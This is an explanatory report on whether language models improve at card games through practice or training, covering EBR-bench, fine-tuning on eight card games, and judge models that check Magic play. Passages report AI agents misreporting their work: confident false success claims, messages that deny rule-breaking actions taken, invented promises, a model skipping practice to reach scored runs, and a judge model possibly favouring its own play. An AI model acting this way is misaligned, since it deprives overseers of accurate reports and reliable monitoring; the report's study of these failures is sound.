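Training on 2,000 expert moves nearly doubled a small model's win rate at TCG-Bench. Training changes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), so the model keeps what it has learned when it starts a new task. People usually get better at a card game by playing it again, and a language model can do something similar within a single run by writing notes after each game and reading them before the next. These notes change the text the model reads but not its weights.

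### Playing the same game 30 times

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests the first kind of learning. In the game, a player explores a wilderness, deals with obstacles and pursues objectives. Epoch AI chose it because it is fairly obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised it. It also takes place almost entirely on cards, so poor vision shouldn't hold models back. The benchmark covers the first five in-game days of a campaign that lasts 20 to 25. An experienced person needs two to four hours to play them and can complete up to 21 objectives.

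Epoch AI published the first results in July, in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026). Each model played the five days 10 or 30 times in a row, with the rulebook, a card database and the map. The researchers told the models that only the last 20% of playthroughs would count, so a model with 30 playthroughs had 24 for practice. They also encouraged the models to take notes.

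GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same at the end as at the beginning. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did better than the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but only because they started at a higher level. Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't use all its practice, ending playthroughs 21 to 24 as quickly as possible to reach the ones that counted.

With only one to three runs per model, these results can't rule out a small improvement, but a large one would have been easy to see because every model stayed far below the expert score of 20.

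### Fatigue

Epoch AI attributes the low scores mainly to poor management of *fatigue*, the game's version of damage. Fatigue moves cards from the top of the player's deck to a separate pile, and the in-game day ends when the deck runs out. The deck therefore serves as the player's health, remaining time and supply of cards. Creatures and obstacles cause fatigue unless the player deals with them. An expert does this first, using few resources, whereas the models often went straight for an objective and took the damage.

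| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random moves | 3.5 | 5.3 |

Players start with 24 cards. If they draw one card per round and lose *f* more to fatigue, the deck lasts 24 / (1 + *f*) rounds, which fits the last column. The models' fatigue, at 2.1, is about halfway between random and expert play. But they gain only a quarter as many rounds over a random player as an expert does, because the same drop in fatigue adds more rounds when fatigue is already low.

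### Too few experiments

Players build a new deck before each playthrough, and Epoch AI estimates that the strongest deck can score up to twice as much as the weakest. The main choices are one of four backgrounds, one of four specialties and one of two roles, which gives 32 basic types of deck. A player could try most of these types in the 24 practice playthroughs, but the models used a single type in at least half of theirs, and in some cases in all of them. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many types as the newer Opus 4.8.

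The models stuck to one deck even though their scores gave little evidence that it was a good one. Some of their failure to learn may therefore come from trying too few decks, since notes about a weak deck don't show how well a better one would have done.

Epoch AI also tested whether models could use lessons written by someone else, by giving them a guide containing all the tactical and strategic advice one experienced player could think of. Models with the guide completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives than in the ordinary 10-playthrough test. Epoch AI considered this a modest gain because the guide "essentially hands models the answer key".

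According to a later note on the same report, a more detailed guide, which recommended a specific deck and listed the steps to follow, had a larger effect. A player has to work out how to apply general advice such as "avoid fatigue" to the cards on the table, but a list of steps leaves much less to work out. The larger gain could therefore come mostly from following instructions rather than from better judgement.

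### Comparison with people

In July, the human baseline was one experienced player who had recently completed 20 of the 21 objectives. That score is evidence that a person can master the game, but it doesn't measure how quickly other people learn it. Epoch AI guessed that beginners would complete 0 to 8 objectives on their first attempt, mostly towards the lower end, and that the models' first attempts were better than those of many inexperienced people.

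Epoch AI then recruited 15 people with varying experience, two of whom dropped out. They played through a text interface built on the same game engine the models used. Each had 10 playthroughs, of which the last two counted. Epoch AI paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, plus bonuses for high scores. The best player completed all 21 objectives. The participants came from the benchmark creators' personal and professional networks, so they may not be typical learners.

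### Newer models

The July result no longer describes the best models. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, frontier models have scored above the median person on average and have occasionally matched the best person. According to the summary of an October update on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page, Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting a powerful card that lets a player bypass much of the game's fatigue and travel. Earlier models had used the card without making full use of it, while the best human participant had used it as Astra did.

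Epoch AI banned the card in September because it wanted to measure more than whether a model discovers one trick. In tests on several other strong models, the ban made no significant difference to their scores.

A high score alone doesn't show that practice helped, since a strong model might do just as well on its first attempt. To separate the two, Epoch AI calculates a learning score:

learning score = *S*₁₀ − *S*₂

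*S*₁₀ is the better of the last two scores in a run of 10 playthroughs. *S*₂ is the better score in a separate run of two playthroughs, where both count and the model has no time to practise. In July, the learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one experimental setting, and other frontier models had gained two to three.

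The most recent result is stronger still. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over 10 playthroughs. It is odd that Ou does not count Opus 5.5's gain of five objectives as the first such improvement, but that gain may not have come from the standard setting.

Comparisons with people need care because Epoch AI has measured people's learning differently. It subtracts the better of a person's first two scores from the better of their last two in the same run. People knew their first attempts wouldn't count, so they may have tried less hard to score on them, which would exaggerate their improvement. Epoch AI found no sign of this in the game transcripts. If it did happen, and Ou uses the same measure, the models are even closer to people than the headline suggests.

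### Notes and memory

Better note-taking may explain part of the change. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark for Epoch AI in July, found that models left contradictions in their notes and recorded irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategies. Epoch AI has since observed that more capable models take better notes and also gain more from practice. But a stronger model is likely to be better at both, so the better notes may not be causing the larger gains.

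The harness also affects a model's memory, because it replaces older parts of a run's text with a summary when the text grows too long. This is called *compaction*. GPT-5.5 scored 13 percentage points higher, or nearly three objectives, with compaction at 250,000 tokens than with compaction near the model's limit, while Claude Fable 5 scored 12 points lower with the earlier compaction. These differences are as large as many of the learning scores, so a poor memory set-up could hide real learning. The memory set-up can't explain GPT-5.5's flat scores in July, though, because that test already used the 250,000-token setting, which suited it better.

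The auditors also suggested giving models many more playthroughs. Epoch AI tried runs of 18 playthroughs but stopped in September because the extra practice cost a lot and made little difference. The models that learn most from practice came out later and might benefit more from longer runs.

### Training on eight card games

Training can produce much larger gains when good examples are available. In *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?*, Wang, Bie and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on Uno, gin rummy, three kinds of poker, riichi mahjong and two popular Chinese card games, DouDizhu and Guandan. In DouDizhu, one "landlord" plays against two "farmers". Guandan has similar rules but is played by two teams of two. Mahjong uses tiles instead of cards, but also has hidden hands and random draws.

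Most of the training examples came from programs that already played these games. The DouDizhu moves came from DouZero, the Guandan moves from DanZero, and the mahjong moves from expert human players on the website Tenhou. For the other five games, the researchers used simple rule-based programs or trained small neural networks of their own. They kept only the winners' moves and left out turns with just one legal action. This produced a million examples for each of the three hardest games and 400,000 for each of the others.

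Each training example gave the model the rules, its hand, the earlier moves and a list of legal actions, followed by the action the expert chose. The training therefore taught models to choose among legal actions. The results don't show whether this training also reduces illegal actions or helps a model track the cards by itself.

The next table covers the three hardest games. The trained models are versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B that learned all eight games from a combined set of 3.1 million examples. A mahjong player gets 3 points for finishing first, 2 for second, 1 for third and 0 for last.

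| Player | DouDizhu, games won | Guandan, rounds won | Mahjong, average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three small models before training | 9–16% | 0% | 0.04–0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 2% | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19% | 2% | 0.05 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 35% | 2% | 0.00 |
| The three small models after training | 85–88% | 63–70% | 1.08–1.38 |

With more training data, the models' win rates in DouDizhu and Guandan gradually approached those of DouZero and DanZero. But the opponents in both games were simple rule-based programs. Two players can have similar records against a weak opponent and still differ greatly in skill, so these win rates don't show that a trained model could compete with DouZero.

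Mahjong was a harder test because the models played against Mortal, a strong mahjong program. Four equal players would average 1.5 points each, and models trained on mahjong alone averaged between 1.33 and 1.44. Each model played only 50 games, so the margin of error is about 0.3 points. The models could be as good as Mortal or noticeably worse, but they are clearly much better than before training.

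### The limits of imitation

When a model learns by copying, how well it plays depends on the quality of the play it copies. In gin rummy, where the examples came from a rule-based program, the trained models scored between 0.18 and 0.19, while GPT-4o scored 0.41 with no training on the game.

The choice of training examples can also teach a model to make weak moves. When the farmers win at DouDizhu, both count as winners, even if one of them played badly. Wang and colleagues suspect that this put weak moves into the training data, which would explain why the models did worse as farmers than as landlords. Among models trained on DouDizhu alone, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model won 86% of its games as landlord and 57% as farmer. The 7-billion-parameter version won 83% and 78%, so the smaller model did better overall.

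### Does one game help with another?

Wang and colleagues also tested each model trained on a single game on the other seven. Training on Guandan helped with DouDizhu, raising Llama's win rate from 16% to 46%, but no model trained on DouDizhu won more than 1% of rounds in Guandan, so that training did not help. Skill may have carried over in only one direction because Guandan is more complex, averaging 49 legal actions per decision compared with 10 in DouDizhu.

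The poker games had more in common. A Qwen model trained on Leduc Hold'em, a simplified form of poker with a six-card deck, scored 7.58 in no-limit Texas Hold'em, up from 1.25 before training and close to the 7.75 of a model trained on no-limit itself. But the opponents in all three poker games played at random, so a few simple betting habits might have been enough to do well in each.

Skills rarely carried over between games with different rules, and training on one game sometimes made a model worse at another. Qwen won 9% of its DouDizhu games before training on mahjong and 2% after.

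When Wang and colleagues trained models on all eight games together, results in DouDizhu and Guandan mostly improved, but Qwen's scores in several other games fell, which they interpret as a conflict between games. The combined set also contained fewer examples of each game, such as 100,000 for no-limit Texas Hold'em instead of 400,000. They chose these amounts because performance had roughly levelled off at those amounts, so the reduction is probably only part of the explanation. Llama's no-limit score, however, rose from 4.92 to 6.02.

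### The effect on other abilities

After training on all eight games, the models did significantly worse on standard tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Wang and colleagues then gave the Llama and GLM models another round of training, with 20,000 examples from each of these three areas and 1,000 from each game. This restored some of the lost ability, more for Llama than for GLM.

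The models kept most of their skill at the games. Llama still won 86% of its DouDizhu games, compared with 87% before the extra round. Its mahjong score fell from 1.38 to 1.08, but over 50 games that difference could be luck.

The loss of general ability could also affect play in a game such as Magic, where players have to read card texts in ordinary English, including those of cards released after the model was trained. A model trained to copy millions of expert moves might play familiar cards well but misread new ones if the training had made it worse at reading. The study didn't test this, since its games use fixed sets of cards or tiles.

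### New cards and changed rules

Training models on rules may carry over to unfamiliar rule sets better than training them on good moves. Bateni, Pratt and Whitehead (2025), in *LLM Game Rule Understanding Through Out-of-Distribution Fine-Tuning*, used solitaire because its rules are simple but allow many variants that play very differently. They described a set of variants in a formal language and generated questions about how a game would progress, with a written explanation of each answer. Models trained on some rule sets did better on those and on others they hadn't seen.

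This result fits with the limited transfer in the card-game study, because the two kinds of training reward different skills. A model trained to copy expert DouDizhu moves can succeed by learning what works in that game, while a model trained to answer questions about many variants has to apply whichever rules are in force, which helps in every variant. Still, new solitaire rules written in the same formal language are a much smaller change than a new Magic card, which may introduce a mechanic that no earlier card used.

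Recent general-purpose models can also play a fairly new card game with some success. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games at the hardest setting of Slay the Spire and 35% at the hardest setting of the sequel, which came out in 2026. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, and top human players win an estimated 95% of games there, compared with 85% in the original. But models have less information about the sequel, so Astra's results suggest that its skill doesn't come only from memorized facts about the original cards.

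By contrast, Amber Eye, the specialised Slay the Spire program, started with almost no knowledge of the original game and learned by playing it. It would probably need further training to play well with substantially different cards. Updating a rules engine, or generating code from the new rules, could keep play legal in the meantime but would not determine which legal action was best.

Training can fix weak play in a known game with plenty of good examples, but nobody has shown that it prepares a model for new Magic cards or changed rules. A direct test would train a model on Magic games that leave out some cards, then check how well it plays with those cards. Testing the model on familiar cards with altered text, before and after training, would also show whether practice makes it more likely to rely on the text it remembers instead of the new text.

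## What happens when a second model judges the play?

Some people who test language models on Magic without a rules engine use a second model to catch players' illegal actions. This judge model doesn't need a program for each card because it can read the card texts, but it can also misread them, as the players do.

### How the arrangement works

When the judge model intervenes during the game, a turn can go as follows:

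1. The player model reads the board, then writes its actions and the board that results from them.
2. The harness sends the judge model either the transcript or only the board that the player claims.
3. The judge model decides whether the play was legal.
4. If it approves, the play stands and the next player starts from the claimed board. If it objects, the player has to redo the play.

Whether a judge model can catch a mistake depends largely on what the harness sends it in the second step. Suppose a player casts Walk with the Ancestors, discovers Galvanic Giant and forgets to put the other three exiled cards back. The claimed board then has 36 cards in the deck and three in exile, which is a possible position in Magic. A judge model that receives only this board cannot find the mistake. If it also receives the transcript, it can detect that four cards left the deck and none went back.

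Human judges at tournaments work in a similar way. According to MTG Wiki's *Judge*, they don't step in to prevent an illegal action but intervene as soon as a player has broken a rule. They answer questions about the rules but may not give strategic advice. A player who disagrees with a ruling can appeal to the head judge. However, a human judge can look at the cards on the table, while a judge model has only text, some of it written by the player it is checking.

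Testers also use judge models to score play afterwards and to assess strategy.

| Judge | When it rules | What it rules on | Effect of a wrong ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judge | During the game, once a player has broken a rule | Legality | The game goes on from a wrong position, unless an appeal succeeds |
| Judge model in the game | After each play | Legality | An illegal play stands, or a player has to redo a legal one |
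| Judge model in MTG Bench | After the turn | Legality, plus a score | The player gets the wrong score |
| Judge model in mage-bench | After the game | Strategy | The count of blunders is wrong |

### Two developers' experiences

The developer spullara had language models play Magic with a third model as judge, and described the results in GregorStocks's February 2026 Hacker News thread about mage-bench. spullara found even the best models "really terrible" at the game, and said the judge helped but was "wrong a lot of the time". spullara thought the models would probably do much better in an environment that enforces the rules, such as MTG Arena.

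The comment links to a code repository, mtgeval, but doesn't name the models or give the number of games, rulings or mistakes. "A lot" could mean one ruling in five or one in fifty, and the mistakes could be illegal plays that the judge allowed, legal plays that it rejected, or both. The comment is a useful first-hand account of the experiment, but it doesn't measure the judge's error rate, and it describes models available by February 2026.

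Callum Ferguson, who developed MTG Bench for MTG Auto Deck, gave a more favourable account in June. In Ferguson's testing, models were much better at checking whether a turn was legal than at playing a legal turn. Ferguson gave no figures for this comparison either.

Both developers can be right, because Ferguson compared judges with players while spullara described how often the judge was wrong. Suppose a player model gets 60% of its turns right and a judge model gets 90% of its rulings right. The judge is much more accurate than the player, but it still makes about five mistakes in a game with 50 rulings, which someone watching could fairly call a lot.

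Checking a play should be easier than making one. A player who casts Walk with the Ancestors and then the Giant has to produce twelve card movements in the right order, while a judge only has to find a fault in the finished list. The judge also doesn't have to choose a play. Its answer is either "legal" or "illegal", so it can guess correctly far more often than a player writing out a whole turn.

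A judge's accuracy is easy to overrate when most turns are legal. If 95% of a player's turns are legal, a judge that approves every turn will be right 95% of the time without catching any illegal ones.

MTG Bench's judge could compare a player's account with the record of deck operations, but spullara's judge may not have had such a record. GPT-5.5 was probably also newer than any model spullara used.

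Anyone who says that a judge is often wrong, or better than the players, needs to know which rulings were correct. Neither developer explains how they established the correct rulings. An experienced player can spot many mistakes by reading a log, but will probably miss some of the subtle mistakes that the judge missed.

### When the judge also takes first place

GPT-5.5 at medium effort did all the legality checks and scoring in MTG Bench and also came first. When the same model plays and judges, both roles are likely to share misunderstandings. If GPT-5.5 misunderstands a card, it may play the card wrongly and then approve the play. It is less likely to share another model's mistakes. Its first place could still be a coincidence, since a model that understands Magic well should be good at both jobs.

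A fairly small bias could account for the lead. GPT-5.5 scored 95.4 and Claude Fable 5 scored 90.3 at the same effort. Suppose, purely for illustration, that these scores are percentages of turns judged legal, so that the judge found 4.6% of GPT-5.5's turns illegal and 9.7% of Fable's. There are two simple ways for the models to be equally good in reality:

- Both make illegal turns 9.7% of the time, and the judge catches all of Fable's but misses about half of its own.
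- Both make illegal turns 4.6% of the time, and the judge also rejects about 5% of Fable's legal turns.

Both are plausible, but no realistic bias would explain the gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 12.8, so the problem mainly affects the order of the leading models.

The scores don't suggest that the judge strongly favoured GPT-5.5, which scored 84.5 at low effort, slightly below Fable 5 at low effort and Gemini 3.5 Flash at medium. The judge also caught Fable's unannounced restart, so it doesn't rely entirely on players' own reports. But nobody knows what GPT-5.5 would have scored at low effort under another judge, so a bias of a few points remains possible.

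A comparison with human judges could settle the matter. Ferguson could take 200 turns from each of the leading models, remove the models' names, and give human judges the card texts, the board before the turn and the record of tool calls. At least two judges would need to rule on each turn independently, because human judges sometimes disagree too. Ferguson could then calculate, for each player model, the share of its illegal turns that GPT-5.5 approved and the share of its legal turns that GPT-5.5 rejected.

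If both rates were about the same for every player, the scores might be too high or too low, but the ranking would hold. But if GPT-5.5 approved its own illegal turns much more often than other models', its first place would be in doubt.

The sample must include turns that GPT-5.5 approved, because any mistakes it missed are among them. The sample must also be fairly large. If 10% of turns are illegal, a sample of 200 contains about 20 illegal turns. That is enough to distinguish a judge that misses half of them from one that misses none, but not a miss rate of 25% from one of 10%.

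Having Claude Fable 5 score the same turns would be a cheaper check. If GPT-5.5 still came first, its lead would be more convincing. If each model put itself first, the scores at the top would clearly depend on the judge, though the test wouldn't show which judge was right.

If GPT-5.5 also judges newer players, a player that understands a difficult card better than GPT-5.5 does could lose points for playing it correctly. The benchmark may then not be able to measure how much better than its judge a player has become.

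### Judging strategy

In mage-bench, XMage already guarantees that every move is legal, so the judge model looks for blunders instead of illegal moves. After a game ends, Claude Opus reviews every decision and marks the ones it considers mistakes. GregorStocks wanted to compare models by how often they blunder as well as by whether they win. This makes sense as a way to save money, because a game cost a dollar or more in February and yields only one result but many decisions.

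GregorStocks wrote in February that "most of the time I agree with Opus's analysis", but mage-bench's own page calls the blunder analysis "currently pretty unreliable" and advises readers not to read too much into it. Both statements can be true. The replay viewer lets readers jump to the decisions that Opus flagged, and readers who agree with most of those flags learn little about the blunders that Opus missed.

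A ruling on strategy is harder to check than a ruling on legality, because the rules don't contain the answer. In chess, a strong program can estimate how much a move reduced a player's chances. In the same discussion, qsort, a former competitive player, explained that this is difficult in Magic because each player knows different cards, so both could reasonably believe they are winning even if both reason perfectly. A judge would have to estimate the probability of winning from what the player making the move knew at the time.

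Hindsight can distort a judge model's assessment. Suppose a player keeps mana available for a counterspell and the opponent never casts anything worth countering. The decision may have been right, but in a finished game log it looks like a wasted turn. The judge can avoid this mistake only if it ignores everything the player didn't know at the time.

The judge may also lack the skill to evaluate the play. According to GregorStocks, models don't always understand the strategy of unusual decks such as Mill, which wins by emptying the opponent's library. Another participant, chc4, noticed that the players constantly used the board to assess whether they were ahead or behind. The board is a poor guide for control decks, which normally fall behind early and recover later. If Opus has the same habit as a judge, it will mark good decisions with these decks as blunders and miss real blunders.

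Claude Opus 4.6 led mage-bench's second season, so the judge again comes from the same family as the top player. The overlap can't affect the Elo ratings, but it could make Opus's blunder rate look too low.

One way to test the blunder analysis would be to check whether players with more blunders lose more often. The judge must not have access to the result, because it might then report more mistakes for the loser, which would make blunders appear to predict losses better than they do.

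### How accurately do models answer rules questions?

Measuring how often judge models answer Magic rules questions correctly, with and without the official rules, would remove much of the uncertainty about them. No such figure seems to have been published, but *MTG-Eval* could supply the questions. It is a dataset of 80,032 question-and-answer pairs for training and testing models. About a third of the questions are about rules, another third about interactions between cards, and the rest about what a card does. Its creators set aside 4,001 pairs for testing.

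The questions in that test were generated automatically from card descriptions, official rulings and known combinations of cards. A model may have read many of those rulings during training, so it could score well from memory and still fail on a new combination.

For now, the evidence on Magic consists of personal accounts. GregorStocks gives mage-bench's players no rulebook, reasoning that models have absorbed the rules from the internet and mostly know how the game works, though they are "fuzzy on specific cards". In *Incorrect output while searching for a Magic*, a post on Google's developer forum, Donald_Wu reported a wrong ruling from Gemini and suspected that it had relied on online discussions instead of the rules. The post doesn't include the question or Gemini's answer, so readers can't tell how hard the question was.

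An obvious remedy is to give the model the rules. They are about 200 pages long, according to *AI solutions for drafting in Magic* (2020), so a harness can either include them all or search for the relevant parts. MTG Judge's *AI-Powered Rules Assistant* uses the official rules and a card search engine, and cites the rules behind its answers so users can check them. Its makers still warn that it is "not always correct" and let users dispute an answer. The warning is credible because a vendor has little reason to exaggerate its product's mistakes, but it doesn't show how common they are.

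Results from other games don't show how much supplying the rules helps the best current models. GPT-6 Astra did well on the Hearthstone Battlegrounds tasks with the card texts supplied, but nobody ran the same tasks without them, and LudoBench's averages combine runs with and without the rulebook. Rule reminders helped the older models in *Rule Synergy Analysis using LLMs* only a little, so having the right rule in the prompt is not always enough.

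### What human judges have to know

Human judges take exams, which give a rough standard for comparison. The figures below come from the exam guide of the former Magic Judge Program. Level 1 judges work mostly at events in local shops, Level 2 judges at more competitive events, and Level 3 judges at major tournaments. The policy questions cover tournament procedure and penalties.

| Exam | Rules questions | Policy questions | Pass mark | Wrong answers allowed |
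|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 18 | 7 | 70% | 7 of 25 |
| Level 2 | 35 | 15 | 80% | 10 of 50 |
| Level 3 | 35 | 15 | 80% | 10 of 50 |

Candidates may not use notes. Since the pass mark covers rules and policy questions together, a Level 1 candidate who answered every policy question correctly could pass with 11 of the 18 rules questions right, or 61%. Pass marks have also varied between organisations, and Judge Academy's *Magic Judge Certification* required 80% at Level 1. It also required an endorsement from an experienced judge or a tournament organiser, because a fully automatic system "can lead to issues". Wizards of the Coast presented a new official programme in November 2026, but its website was still empty when *New Judge Program, Who Dis?* (Prillaman, 2026) reported on it.

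Exam writers choose questions that catch people out, whereas many questions at a real table are routine, so a pass mark of 70% or 80% doesn't mean that human judges get a fifth or more of their rulings wrong. The examiner also goes through the wrong answers with the candidate afterwards. A model that was wrong about 20% of ordinary plays would be a much worse judge than a person who scored 80% on the exam.

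Magic Judges' *A Rules Quiz for Magic* (2026) contains 20 questions in the style of these exams. In one, an enchantment called Leader's Talent has become a creature. It is at level 2 and has several counters that make it larger. Its controller pays to raise it to level 3, and the opponent responds with Heartless Act, which can remove up to three counters from a creature. The question is whether the opponent can remove the level. Four of the five answer choices wrongly treat the level as a counter. A level on this kind of card is a status, not a counter, so Heartless Act can't remove it and the card still reaches level 3.

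A tester could easily give such a quiz to a model. To find out what the official rules contribute, the tester could ask each question three times: with only the card names, with the cards' full texts, and with the full texts plus the rulebook. If the card texts improved the answers but adding the rulebook didn't, the model's main weakness would be remembering cards. If only adding the rulebook improved them, the main weakness would be the general rules.

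Twenty questions are too few for a precise result, though. A model that got 16 right would score 80%, but its true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. The quiz answers have also been online since March, so newer models may have seen them. A fair test would need a few hundred new questions, marked by human judges.

Even a perfect exam score wouldn't prove that a model can judge a game. Exam questions describe the situation completely, and candidates are allowed to assume that nothing else affects it. They can also assume that the actions described were legal, unless one of the answers suggests otherwise. A judge model in a game without a rules engine can't assume either. It has to work out the position from the transcript before it can apply the rules, and even if it knows every rule, it can still approve an illegal play if it is wrong about which cards are on the table.

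## Why does a judge model leave errors in the game?

A judge model that rules on every action can be wrong in two ways. Its *miss rate* is the share of illegal actions it approves, and its *false-objection rate* is the share of legal actions it rejects. Even when both rates are low, the judge can make so many rulings per game that most games include at least one wrong ruling.

### The arithmetic of one game

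Suppose, for illustration, that the players take 200 actions in a game and eight of them are illegal. The judge misses 10% of illegal actions and wrongly rejects 5% of legal ones. On average, it catches 7.2 of the eight illegal actions and rejects 9.6 of the 192 legal ones, so only about seven of the roughly 17 actions it rejects are illegal. If its misses are independent, it has a 43% chance of catching all eight illegal actions (0.9^8), so most such games would still contain at least one that it approved.

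If a share *s* of *n* actions is illegal, the miss rate is *m* and the false-objection rate is *f*, then

share of objections that are right = *s*(1 − *m*) / [*s*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *s*)*f*]

chance of catching every illegal action = (1 − *m*)^(*ns*)

The next table keeps the same judge and the same 200 actions, and changes only how many are illegal.

| Illegal actions | Right objections | Wrong objections | Share of objections that are right | Chance of catching every illegal action |
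|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.5%) | 0.9 | 10.0 | 8% | 90% |
| 2 (1%) | 1.8 | 9.9 | 15% | 81% |
| 8 (4%) | 7.2 | 9.6 | 43% | 43% |
| 20 (10%) | 18.0 | 9.0 | 67% | 12% |
| 50 (25%) | 45.0 | 7.5 | 86% | under 1% |

When the players are weak, most of the judge's objections are right, though it almost always misses some illegal actions. Nearly all its objections are wrong when the players are strong. The judge can therefore seem much less reliable in a game between two strong players than in one between two weak players.

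A judge's mistake can lead to others. If the judge approves an illegal action, its later rulings are based on a wrong board. A player whose legal play is rejected may also replace it with a worse one. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests this second problem outside games by falsely telling agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) that their correct work contains errors, and reports that the agents then damage that work.

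### Measured error rates

Nobody seems to have published these two rates for Magic. In other fields, where people or programs can establish the right verdict, judge models differ enormously.

For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had three models write 200 solutions to recent olympiad mathematics problems. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps, and 29 models then marked the same steps. GPT-5 did best, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5%, which is the average of the share of correct steps it approved and the share of wrong steps it caught. The weaker judges approved nearly everything. GPT-4.1's published scores imply that it approved about 98% of correct steps and caught only about 14% of wrong ones.

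The judge in *PROBE* (2026), a study of whether tool-using agents follow written policies, had the opposite fault. It reported violations in 159 of 207 cases, while the two human annotators found them in 42. It caught 38 of those 42, the same 90% as in the example above, but its other 121 reports were wrong.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) needed no human marking because its faults were inserted at known steps. A program produced correct runs of a customer-support agent that looks up orders and issues refunds, then copied some of them with one fault added to each copy. The set contained 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones. In one setup, the judge, a small model called Qwen2.5 14B, was given only the customer's request and the final reply. In the other, it was given the full run and told to check each step.

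| Judge and material | Faults missed | Correct cases rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative judge above | 10% | 5% |
| *PROBE*, policy cases | 10% | 73% |
| Mohammadi, every step | 14% | 0% |
| Mohammadi, request and reply only | 39% | 33% |
| Pandit and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 2.5% |
| Pandit and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | 86% | 2% |

The step-checking judge objected to none of the 100 correct runs, but with so small a sample, its true false-objection rate could be as high as 3.6%. Mohammadi calculates that at that rate, if 5% of runs were faulty, as might happen in real use, only 55% of its objections would be right. With the same share of faulty runs, only 9% of objections would be right for the judge that had just the request and the reply.

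These are small or older models, and the task was customer support rather than Magic. Still, the rates show that a judge's errors can almost all be of one kind, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether it will let illegal actions through or keep interrupting legal play.

### When checking is easier than playing

A judge has an advantage when a correct answer is hard to find but easy to confirm. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models solve nine kinds of problem and check answers to them, and found that checking helped most with logic and mathematics. Solving a Sudoku takes a search, but checking a finished grid only requires looking for repeated numbers. Checking the product of two matrices has no comparable shortcut, and checking a factual answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

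Pandit and colleagues also found that models marked their own proofs more accurately than they wrote them. On most problems, a model judged a larger share of the steps accurately than it had written correctly. Part of the difference is because a yes-or-no mark is easier to guess than a step of a proof.

A turn of Magic requires both kinds of check. If a player casts Walk with the Ancestors, a judge with an accurate board can quickly confirm that the player has five untapped lands and one of them produces green mana. Checking the new board is more like the matrix problem, because the judge has to carry out the card movements and compare its result with the player's.

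Even the quick check becomes difficult if the judge has to reconstruct the board from the transcript. The judge can't rely on the final position alone, because an agent can reach its goal after an illegal step, as *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) points out. A plan is valid only if every action is allowed in the state in which the agent takes it, so the judge needs the board as it stood before each action.

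A judge that receives only public information also can't determine whether a player held the card they cast. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes the same difficulty in office software, where an action can look acceptable but break a rule because of a fact the model wasn't given. More reasoning can't supply the missing fact, so the harness has to give the judge the player's hand.

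A judge without the necessary facts can still appear to catch errors. In Mohammadi's test, four of the six kinds of fault, such as issuing a refund without first checking that the customer was entitled to it, left the agent's reply unchanged. The judge that saw only the request and reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the kind. But it received identical text for the matching correct runs and flagged them just as often, so it did no better than chance.

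### Accepting the player's account

A judge may also trust a summary that is wrong. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines agents that report success when the system's records show failure. In AppWorld, a set of simulated personal apps, these false reports accounted for 76% of failures among agents that announce when they have finished. Judge models tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had done the work.

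*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) found a related mismatch between agents' messages and their actions in a simulated bank. In 26% of the 287 episodes where an agent broke a rule, two judge models agreed that its message denied the action it had taken. Someone who read only the messages would have recorded these episodes as correct refusals. The scripted follow-up question was worded as if the agent had refused, which may have encouraged some of the denials.

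A judge given the full record won't necessarily compare the summary with it. In 50 of Mohammadi's runs, the agent followed the procedure correctly but ended its reply with an invented promise. The step-checking judge missed 41 of them. In one case, the reply mentioned cancelling a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record, and the judge went through all six steps and approved the run. Of the four invented sentences used, the judge caught one every time and the other three only once in 42 runs combined.

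The equivalent in Magic would be a judge that correctly approves every action in a turn but then misses an error in the board the player writes down for the next turn.

### Three judges instead of one

Adding judges seems an obvious remedy. If three judges each miss 10% of illegal actions independently, a majority vote misses an action only when at least two of them do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

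If three judges vote and their mistakes are independent, the majority misses 2.8% of rule errors, compared with 10% for a single judge. A false-objection rate of 5% likewise falls to 0.7%, or between one and two wrong objections in the 200-action game instead of almost ten. But if all three judges miss the same errors, the majority still misses 10%.

Different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong answer at random. For a second set of 349 models, tested on questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

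*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models as judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two responses to 400 prompts with reference answers. They were right 92% of the time on average. A majority vote of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 98% of the time, but the vote of these three was right 93.3% of the time. On 300 pairs about safety, the models averaged 71% and their majority vote scored 68%.

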